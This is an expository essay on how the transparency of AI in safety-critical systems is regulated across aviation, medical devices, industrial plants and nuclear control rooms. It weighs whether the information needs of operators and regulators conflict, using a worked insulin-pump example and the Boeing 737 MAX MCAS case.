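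According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft keeps the basic split between the two kinds of explainability. A smaller change may come from the ethics objectives. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation about the new rules, Waller marked one item on interaction with AI for transfer to explainability. This could mean that telling operators they are dealing with an AI will count as part of explaining it.

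Makers also need agreed methods for meeting the objectives. EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical standards for aviation, is working on a standard for this called ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) calls ED-324 the first dedicated standard for governing AI in aviation and gives its target date as December 2026.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its roadmap for AI safety in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first. According to The Air Current, the 31-page "living document" sets out seven guiding principles, favours small steps and treats AI as a tool rather than a human. EASA's Issue 2, by comparison, has 283 pages of objectives and worked examples.

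The two authorities agree on much. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that continued learning may worsen performance and weaken the original safety case. The FAA also holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself".

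They differ more in how the regulator gets its information. The FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would tell makers to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early in development. It also expected to take part directly in AI projects because they are new or unusual, according to Unmanned Airspace. This approach lets the FAA ask for whatever each system requires without first writing rules for every technique. However, makers cannot know in advance what the FAA will want, and pilots have no published list like EXP-10 to EXP-19 to compare a new display with.

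In a research plan for certifying new technology in US airspace, the FAA acknowledges that its traditional software assurance methods do not address learning from data or the difficulty of evaluating explainability.

Air traffic control in the United States raises a further problem because the FAA both runs the service and regulates its safety, so it operates and regulates the same AI tool. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported in October that the House transportation committee wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks. An outside review could provide some of the independence that normally comes from a maker applying to a separate authority, but only if the FAA kept records that an outsider can follow.

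## Rules for medical devices, machinery and industrial plant

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also divides information by audience. EASA uses two kinds of explainability, while the Act has a separate article for each main audience. These articles cover "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives safety components in critical infrastructure and in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Under the Act, the maker is the "provider" and the operating organisation is the "deployer".

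### One article for each audience

| Article | What the maker provides | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation | Authorities and the bodies that certify for them |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Whoever monitors the system or traces a fault |
| 13 | Instructions for use, and output that people can interpret | The operating organisation |
| 14 | The means to understand, override and stop the system | The person supervising it |

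Under Article 11, the maker must write the technical documentation before selling the system and keep that documentation up to date. It is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products under EU law. A recital reprinted by Springlex (2024) lists the contents, including the system's capabilities and limits, its algorithms and data, and how the maker trained and tested it. An annex adds what the system is meant to optimise and what human oversight it needs. For the water tank, the file would cover the reward and the operator's controls. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the maker of a product such as a medical device puts this material in a single file with the documents required by product law.

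Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: finding situations in which the system may be dangerous or may have changed substantially, and helping both the maker monitor it after sale and the operating organisation monitor it. For some biometric systems, the Act specifies what the log must contain, such as when each use began and ended. It doesn't do this for a valve controller or an insulin pump, so a lawful log may contain too little for an investigator to reconstruct an accident.

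The Act generally requires makers and operating organisations to keep logs for at least six months, while makers must keep the technical documentation for ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). If an investigator learns of a slowly developing fault after eight months, the logs of what the system did could already have been deleted, even though the technical documentation is still available.

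According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, maintenance and any changes the maker has already planned. The maker has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore requires output that the operating organisation can interpret, but not necessarily an account of the model's reasons. A screen showing the tank's target, valve opening and predicted level might be enough. This requirement is reasonable, given the results of the experiments with operators.

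According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person supervising the system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't specify how much time an operator should have or how many errors they should catch.

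An insulin pump worn at home doesn't fit this scheme well, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, Article 13's instructions are for deployers, so they don't cover the wearer. The wearer still gets instructions under medical device law.

### What authorities may inspect

Authorities can see much more than operating organisations can. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, have full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. They can obtain source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements and tests and checks based on the maker's data and documents have proved insufficient.

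Source code may matter less for a learned controller than these conditions suggest, because the controller's behaviour depends mainly on its learned parameters. Article 74 does not explicitly mention the trained model. Another part of the Act lets notified bodies examine a trained model and its parameters, but only when other reasonable means have failed. An authority may therefore learn more from running the system than from reading its code.

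Confidentiality rules make this access easier for makers to accept. *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. A maker can therefore show an authority its training method without revealing it to competitors. Authorities can still issue warnings, but operators at other plants may hear about a weakness only if an authority decides to warn them.

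It is less clear how an authority should judge a system's transparency. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, examined the draft Act and found little guidance on how to certify transparency, which left room for makers to regulate themselves. They also argued that the law treats transparency as a means to goals such as accountability, while much explainability research treats it as an end. Under the legal view, a maker who submits a heat map still has to show what it helps someone do.

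### The dates and the 2026 amendment

The duties in Articles 11 to 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the delay was needed because countries were late in appointing authorities and certifiers and there were no agreed technical standards.

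Older designs get a longer exemption. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a medical device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. This spares makers from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to put off improvements.

The Act still covers medical devices directly. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where makers can skip some of the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal protection. The Commission can limit any of Articles 11 to 14 in this way. The case for a limit is strongest for technical documentation, because device makers already prepare a detailed file. It is weaker for Article 14, because device law has no equally specific rule on over-reliance.

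The amendment treats machinery differently, removing AI in machines from most of the Act and instructing the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

### What the FDA wants to see and what it wants users to know

In the United States, the FDA divides the information mainly between the maker's application, called a submission, and the label, which includes the user manual. Its most detailed advice is a draft guidance from January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers submissions for devices with at least one AI function, and the design, deployment and maintenance of those devices. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026 and that the FDA aimed to finish it within 12 months. FDA guidance does not bind makers, but a maker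 that departs from it has to satisfy the reviewers in another way.

The draft asks the maker to submit:

- the device's inputs and outputs, how much it does automatically and who will use it
- a risk assessment that includes the danger of users misunderstanding or missing information
- how the maker collected and labelled the data and kept test data separate from training data
- the model's structure and how the maker trained it
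- test results, including results for different groups of patients
- plans for cybersecurity and, where needed, for monitoring performance after sale
- the screens and the label.

The label should tell users that the device contains AI, what the AI does, what information it uses, how well it performed and where it may fail. The FDA suggests a model card, a short summary of these facts.

The FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint transparency principles in June 2024. These define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device to the relevant audiences, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Because the logic is only included when available, a device can follow the principles without explaining each output. The regulators also advise makers to consider when and where people need information.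 For example, a warning about an unreliable reading should appear on the screen when the reading does, as well as in the manual.

The FDA also expects makers of many devices to test whether people can use them safely. Its guidance on such tests recommends at least 15 people from each main group of users. If 10% of users would misread an alarm, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

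If only 2% of users would misread it, the chance that the test reveals the problem falls to about 26%. The test is good at finding common misunderstandings but can easily miss a rare one. It still gives the regulator direct evidence of how users understand it, which a file on the model cannot provide.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how device makers can get approval for future model updates in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that a change covered by the plan needs no new application, but that the guidance also sets out labelling duties and explains when a new application is still required.

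The FDA is working on rules for generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess devices that use it, before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as combining how independently a device acts with how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports using both factors to decide what evidence a device needs. The same factors could also help decide what information goes to the regulator and what goes to the user, much as in EASA's guidance.

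### An insulin controller from submission to screen

Suppose a maker develops a neural network that chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. A separate, fixed rule caps each dose and pauses insulin when glucose is low. The table uses invented details to show how the information might be divided.

| Subject | In the submission | On the label | What the patient or clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
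| Use | Adults with type 1 diabetes, at home | The same, with a warning for people who take hydroxyurea | Whether automatic dosing is on |
| Model | Inputs, structure, training method and the penalty for low glucose | The pump uses machine learning and does not retrain itself | Current glucose, its trend and recent doses |
| Data | Sources, patients' ages and proof that test patients were not in the training data | A short description of the patients | Nothing |
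| Performance | Full trial results, including the worst nights | Average time in the target range and time too low | The patient's own figures, with a two-week report for the clinician |
| Failures | Tests with false readings, missed meals and lost signals | Causes of false readings and what to do about them | "Signal lost. Pump is using your preset rate." |
| Updates | The change plan and its pass marks | A note that the plan exists | A notice of what changed |

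The trial results need careful interpretation. Suppose 300 people wear the pump for 13 weeks, and none has severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that they need someone else's help. The trial lasts 300 × 91 × 24 = 655,200 hours. With 95% confidence, the rate is below

3 ÷ 655,200 ≈ 1 in 218,000 hours

The trial results are consistent with a rate as high as about one case per wearer every 25 years, or 4,000 cases a year among 100,000 wearers. The FDA therefore has reason to ask about the dose cap and about monitoring after sale, even if the trial went perfectly.

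Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, shows why the patient needs the label as well as the screen. It makes some glucose sensors read too high. Suppose the sensor reads 210 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. A simple correction would be

(210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2 units

If the true level is 120, two units would eventually take it towards 20, where the patient could lose consciousness or die. A real controller would probably spread the insulin out and cut back as the readings fell, but nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The screen might show a message that the pump gave more insulin because glucose was high. Although this would accurately describe why the controller acted, it would be useless to the patient, who needs the warning about the drug or a separate blood test.

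The change plan might let the maker retrain the network once a year on data from new sensors. Before each release, the maker tests the new version on stored data and in a simulator. It passes only if it keeps patients in the target range for at least as long as the current version does and adds no more than 0.2 percentage points (about three minutes a day) to the time spent too low. The maker must also check each age group separately, since the average could be good even if older people had more low readings. Use by young children would fall outside this plan and need a new submission.

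Most of the technical information stays with the FDA, which must ensure that the few warnings patients receive are the right ones. US rules for this class of controller also require a record of its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so an investigator can see what happened.

### Industrial plants and the separate safety system

Industrial plants differ because their main standard allows much of the safety evidence to be about equipment other than the AI. That standard, IEC 61508, is the general standard for functional safety and covers equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the tank's float switch. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that rarely has to act may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

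A plant can leave its everyday controller outside the safety system if the two are independent. It then cannot claim that the controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, so the safety system has to provide the rest of the protection. Suppose a plant tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years, and the AI lets the water reach the float switch once in 11 years. The highest acceptable chance that the switch fails when needed is

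(1/5,000) ÷ (1/11) = 0.0022

That is about 1 in 450, which calls for SIL 2. If the AI lets the water reach the switch once every two years, the limit falls to 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, and the switch needs SIL 3. The assessor therefore has to know how often the AI lets the water reach the switch, but not why it chose each valve opening. The Yokkaichi plant's separate interlocks and emergency shutdown fit this pattern.

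These standards do little to inform control-room operators about the AI. IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, requires displays to show when a safety function has acted and when someone has bypassed it. It doesn't require them to show a learned controller's aims or its next valve movement. A plant could therefore meet the standards with a display as uninformative as the one Bainbridge warned about, as long as the safety system works.

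The rules are much stricter when AI is part of the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and anyone who does so has to justify it. A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives a more detailed account by sorting AI according to its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Closes the inlet to prevent an overflow |
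| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Checks the float switch for wear |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Writes code for the switch, or suggests tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Sets the valve and so affects how often the switch must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Forecasts the monthly water bill |

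The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, which may be possible for a small decision tree. Class II needs additional methods, such as formal proofs or a safety monitor. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. A neural network that sets the tank's valve could therefore be acceptable at level C but very hard to justify at A1.

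ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, but it contains guidance, not requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Both are mainly for engineers and assessors. Even full compliance with them would leave much of the design of the operator's screen to other standards.

### Machines that must communicate their plans

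The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that can affect safety. Where relevant, the Regulation requires a machine whose behaviour can evolve and that works with some autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators, such as "what it is going to do and why". For example, a warehouse robot might project an arrow onto the floor before it turns.

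Machines of this kind must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of changes to safety software must remain available for five years. Under the Regulation, the only purpose of both records is to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives factory staff no right to use the data to learn from near misses. A notified body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

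The 2026 amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to add further AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on documentation, logs, instructions and human oversight, but the list leaves out the Act's duties for deployers, such as assigning trained people to supervise the system. Employers still have training duties under workplace safety law, but the change could leave machines with good controls for supervision and no AI-specific rule about who should use those controls.

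Process controllers are harder to classify under the EU AI Act. Its list of critical infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. AI that controls a tank might therefore be high-risk at a waterworks but not at a chemical plant, unless it is part of a regulated product such as pressure equipment.

Under the 2026 amendment, AI that only improves performance or convenience also does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. An AI that saves steam on a distillation column seems to fall into this group, but it might cause an accident if it set a valve wrongly and the interlocks also failed. The wording does not make clear whether authorities should consider the interlocks when judging the danger. If they do, a controller that surprises its operators could remain outside the Act's rules on human oversight.

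### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules for both the regulator and the control room, partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the state of the plant and reduced the emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required designs to include a console showing a minimum set of plant safety measurements. NRC staff also review control-room designs, and their guidance calls for tests with crews in a simulator.

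Much of nuclear regulators' published work on AI is still preparation. The first aim of the NRC's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 is to make the agency ready to assess AI. The plan describes four levels, from AI that assists human decisions to AI that decides without human intervention. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends starting from existing nuclear safety practice, considering the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and designing the surrounding system to tolerate its errors. The paper offers principles for developers and regulators but sets no binding rules for what a control-room screen must show.

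Existing control-room reviews could fill part of that gap. If an AI commands a valve to close and the valve sticks open, a display that shows only the AI's plan would repeat the mistake made at Three Mile Island, where a panel light showed the command to close instead of the valve's actual position. Reviewers can ask that the display show the measured valve position next to the AI's command, then test whether a crew notices when the two disagree.

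## Whether the two needs conflict

A display of a valve's measured position helps the crew and gives the reviewer something to test. It is less obvious that one design can serve both when the subject is the reasoning of a learned controller. The argument for a conflict has four premises:

1. Operators need information that is brief, selective and on time.
2. Regulators need information that is complete, faithful and reproducible.
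3. Selecting information for operators removes what regulators need, and giving operators everything overloads them.
4. One design, one budget and one approved interface have to serve both.

If all four are true, a maker who improves transparency for one audience will tend to make it worse for the other.

The argument is plausible, because an operator has no use for the 4,417 learned numbers in the tank's neural network, and a regulator could not approve the network using only what the operator's screen shows.

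Skraaning and colleagues describe a similar pair of needs in nuclear plants. Operators need comprehensibility, which means being able to understand and predict the automation. Plant owners and regulators need traceability, which means being able to find out how and why it failed. Skraaning and colleagues consider both central to safe operation and do not treat them as conflicting. Different needs can be compatible, just as a driver needs a speedometer and a mechanic needs a wiring diagram for the same car.

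### Whether operators need only a little

One objection is that operators want to see an automated system's inner workings when it fails. Zou and Borst's survey offers some support for this, but its statistics are weak.

Operators also have the least time to read during a failure. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people in a crisis can take 10 minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. If the water in the tank rises by 20 centimetres a minute from its normal 2 metres, it reaches the 3-metre limit in five minutes. Reading a long explanation uses up some of that time.

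Operators may need a lot of information in total, but only a little at a time. An operator with five minutes to act at night may have had a week of training, and can study the log the next morning. The need for brevity applies to the screen during an event, and much less to manuals and courses.

Some automation needs no explanation while it works. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skid without telling the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. They also warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them.

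### Whether regulators need everything

Regulators often accept less than a complete account of a model. Industrial standards let a plant leave its everyday controller outside the safety system, and some of the people Decker and colleagues interviewed thought black-box tests would be enough. Those who wanted explanations to play a part disagreed about who should produce them. Certifiers need access to the model to apply explanation methods themselves, and may see only the results if the developer has to apply them.

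More documents can also make a system harder for a regulator to understand. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found the documentation so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether the aircraft's flight control system met the rules.

Regulators therefore also need information to be selected for them. They need a clear path from each safety claim to its evidence, and the power to ask for more. This is risky because the maker usually selects the information, and a regulator is unlikely to ask about a function it has never heard of.

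### Whether one interface has to serve both

The strongest reply to the argument that the two needs conflict is that makers can inform operators and regulators separately, as EASA's guidance and the EU AI Act already expect. A maker can show operators less on screen without cutting the documentation it gives regulators.

The two channels still share a budget. Suppose a maker has 1,000 hours for transparency work. If every hour serves only one audience, an even split gives each 500. Now suppose 400 hours go into work that serves both, such as an alarm for leaving the design domain. The operator hears the alarm, and the regulator receives its error rates. Splitting the other 600 hours evenly gives each audience

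400 + 300 = 700 hours

The operator and the regulator are both better off, but giving the operator another 100 hours would still take 100 from the regulator unless the maker found more work that serves both. This limit is real, but it is a weak argument that the two needs conflict in any special way, because a maker with a fixed budget must also choose between transparency and unrelated work such as painting the tank.

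Giving operators and regulators information through separate channels makes the general argument that their needs conflict much weaker. Some trade-offs remain, because the operator's screen is part of what the regulator approves, and because some information affects people's privacy, business or legal position once anyone has it.

### Short explanations and faithful ones

For automation that is too opaque to understand fully, Skraaning and colleagues propose "attainable comprehension". Operators would get a simplified rationale that lets them justify the system's actions and trust it. The danger is that a false rationale can also lead operators to trust the system.

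In an earlier example, the tank's valve opened from 40% to 65% because the level was low and the outflow was high. A screen with room for one reason might show "outflow high". An operator who read this would expect the valve to return to 40% when the outflow became normal, but it would go to 50% because the level would still be low. Adding the two words "level low" prevents this mistake. A battery controller with 21 inputs is harder to explain, because no short message can list everything that may have mattered.

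Leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one. If the controller reacted to a faulty outflow sensor and the screen showed only "level low", the operator would not know to check the sensor. A regulator can tolerate omissions if it knows how the software selects what to leave out and how often operators make wrong predictions as a result. An average error rate is not enough, because a simple model that matches the controller 98% of the time can still be wrong whenever the tank is nearly full.

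This trade-off grows with the number of inputs that matter at once. It is smaller for displays of plans and predicted results, which operators tend to prefer, because these can be short and are not presented as the model's reasons.

### Displays that adapt and displays that stay as approved

Experienced air traffic controllers in the ARTIMATION trials preferred less explanation, while some students wanted more. A display that adapts to its user could suit both groups, but it would be harder to approve. Suppose it has ten items that users can switch on or off:

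2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions

Testing each version with 15 people, the minimum the FDA recommends for each main user group, would take 15,360 participants. If the maker locks six of the items on, only 16 versions remain, and 240 participants are enough. Testers would not try every combination in practice, but the more versions there are, the more likely they are to miss a confusing one.

Meeting both needs is harder still if the software decides what to show. For example, it might hide the sensor warnings because one operator never opens them. The plant would then be using a screen without warnings, although the regulator approved one that included them. After a shift change, the next operator might see different information about the same tank. After an accident, the investigator would also have to establish which version was on the screen.

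Here the regulator's need limits what operators can have. A few tested presets that always show the most important items would keep much of the benefit for most users, but anyone whose needs fall between the presets would still lose some of it.

### Records and the people in them

Records for investigators cover people as well as machines, and operators may reasonably worry about who else will use them.

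An incomplete record can be dangerous. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, another crew flew the same aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, with the same fault. They regained control by using switches to cut the power that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain afterwards reported several warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches. The next crew therefore lacked information that could have helped them.

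Whatever the captain's reason, fear of punishment would make such gaps more common. It can also distort the data that regulators rely on. Suppose operators override the tank's AI 20 times a month, and the number falls to eight after managers start reviewing each override with the operator's name attached. A regulator might conclude that the AI has improved, when operators have only become afraid to override it.

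Rules on how people may use the data can reduce this problem. In the United States, the FAA generally may not use data from approved voluntary flight-data programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Johnsen and Park also argue that learning from accidents should come before blame. Some conflict over privacy remains even with good rules, because removing names is less effective at a small plant, where the shift rota shows who was at the controls, and because a regulator sometimes needs to identify someone who keeps disabling an alarm.

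### Trade secrets and security

A maker can show its model to a regulator under confidentiality rules, but it can't expect thousands of operators to keep a secret. Some explanations also make a model easier to copy. Take a controller with 21 inputs and a simple formula:

u = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₁x₂₁

A competitor who sees only the inputs and the output needs 22 well-chosen observations to work out the 22 unknown numbers. If the screen also shows the gradient for each input, one observation is enough, because the gradients are the b values. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that gradients can also make neural networks much easier to copy.

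Operators seldom need gradients, so leaving out such details to protect the model usually also keeps their screens short. A maker can therefore easily withhold something for commercial reasons and say it would only have distracted the operator.

Security is a harder problem because a warning that helps operators can also help an attacker. One flawed network in an earlier example opened the valve to 16% when the tank was nearly full and the outflow sensor read 20 litres per second. An attacker who could fake that reading could flood the tank. A sensor can also stick by accident, so operators need protection from the flaw. Until the maker fixes it, the plant could tell them to close the inlet by hand if the valve is open when the tank level is above 2.8 metres. An attacker would learn little from this warning, but operators would have no reason to check the outflow sensor. The regulator needs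 the full details of the flaw and has to decide whether the short warning is safe enough.

### Explanations that shift responsibility

An explanation can also change who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, compares some operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the failure takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. These cases show how blame can shift but don't establish how often this happens.

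Suppose the tank's screen shows "confidence: medium" for 20 seconds, among 30 other lines. If the tank overflows, the maker can point out that the operator was warned. The extra line may have satisfied a transparency rule while leaving the operator worse off. But a record of what the screen showed could also protect the operator, for example by proving that the warning appeared too late to act on.

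In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, Green argued, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the institutions that adopted it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green studied government decisions, such as those in criminal courts, and a pilot with regular simulator training may do better than a court official. But experiments have not established that explanations help operators catch an AI's mistakes, so Green's demand for evidence applies to control rooms too.

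This creates the most serious of the five conflicts. If a regulator accepts weaker evidence about the machine because an informed person is watching it, giving the operator more information leaves the regulator with less. The operator then becomes the main protection against faults that nobody has looked for properly. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, described a similar assumption to Congress after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Boeing had said it did not classify a failure of the aircraft's new software as critical because it assumed the pilots would be the final safeguard.

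### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

That software was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It was conventional software, not AI, and its logic was simple enough for anyone involved to explain, which makes it a useful test. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS responded by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

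The fullest account is the House committee's September 2020 report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is not politically neutral, but they drew on internal Boeing documents and interviews. The table follows the report's chronology.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What pilots and airlines learned | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing about the test | Nothing about the test |
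| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system | Little about MCAS as a separate function | Early briefings presented it as a change to speed trim |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Boeing got permission to take MCAS out of the manual | The official who gave permission did not know about the new version |
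| March 2017 | The aircraft received FAA certification | The approved computer course took about two hours | Knowledge of the new version varied between departments |
| November 2018, after the Lion Air crash | Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on the 6th and a message about MCAS on the 10th | The bulletin did not mention MCAS, but the later message described it | An emergency order on the 7th did not mention MCAS either |

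After the 2016 change, two full activations of MCAS could move the stabiliser 5 degrees. The original version would have needed more than eight activations to move it that far. About three hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the change.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA and described it as new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and sometimes described it as new.

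The information did not reach everyone who needed it. The US transport department's inspector general examined the certification and found, according to Courthouse News, that FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the revision, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA did its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Several FAA engineers told the inspector general they had never before seen a full picture of how MCAS worked. By then, the aircraft had been in service for more than a year and 189 people had died in the Lion Air crash.

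Following the established certification process was evidently not enough to ensure that the FAA understood MCAS. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of a new aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing. According to HSToday's report on a later audit by the inspector general, Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

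### Why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a reason much like the first premise of the argument that the two needs conflict. He said that Boeing wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and that "we don't add more information than what is useful for the pilots".

A pilot in an emergency needs to know what to do more than what a system is called. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, although their manual did not describe MCAS.

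But pilots also have to recognise which emergency they are in. The Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA and was not specifically required to.

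The company's records also suggest another motive. According to notes from the 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact", and a related entry mentioned the cost of changing manuals and training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably.

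Simulator training would also have taken a long time. In January 2020, Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. If each simulator ran for 20 hours a day and trained two pilots every two hours, the airline could train

3 × 10 × 2 = 60 pilots a day

At that rate, training everyone would take about 167 days. Boeing therefore had strong reasons to keep the manual and the regulator's questions short, whatever it believed about pilots' attention. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone or had judged badly.

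### Conflict or shared loss

Pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and important parts of the FAA did not understand it, so the case does not show a conflict between the two needs. If it did, one audience should have gained from what the other lost. For example, pilots might have had a short manual while the FAA received a complete account, or the FAA might have had to accept less so that pilots could have more.

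When operators lost information about MCAS, the regulator lost it too, because the draft manual written for operators was also a source for the regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that after MCAS disappeared from the draft, the FAA board responsible for judging training needs was "not fully aware" of the function, so the board was in no position to decide whether pilots needed training on it.

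The same thing happened with an alert that should have appeared when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. The alert was a standard feature of the certified design, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing employees knew this, yet the company kept delivering aircraft without a working alert and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. The committee notes that Boeing and the FAA do not consider the alert critical to safety. Even so, a working alert could have warned the Lion Air crew of a faulty sensor, and if Boeing had reported the problem properly, the FAA would have known that the aircraft did not match their approved design.

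MCAS needed a new design as well as better documentation, because one bad sensor could make it repeatedly push the nose down. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, four months after airlines received Boeing's description of the system. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists four required design changes, including new flight control software to prevent false activations and a working alert for sensor disagreement. The alert helps pilots, and a regulator can test it.

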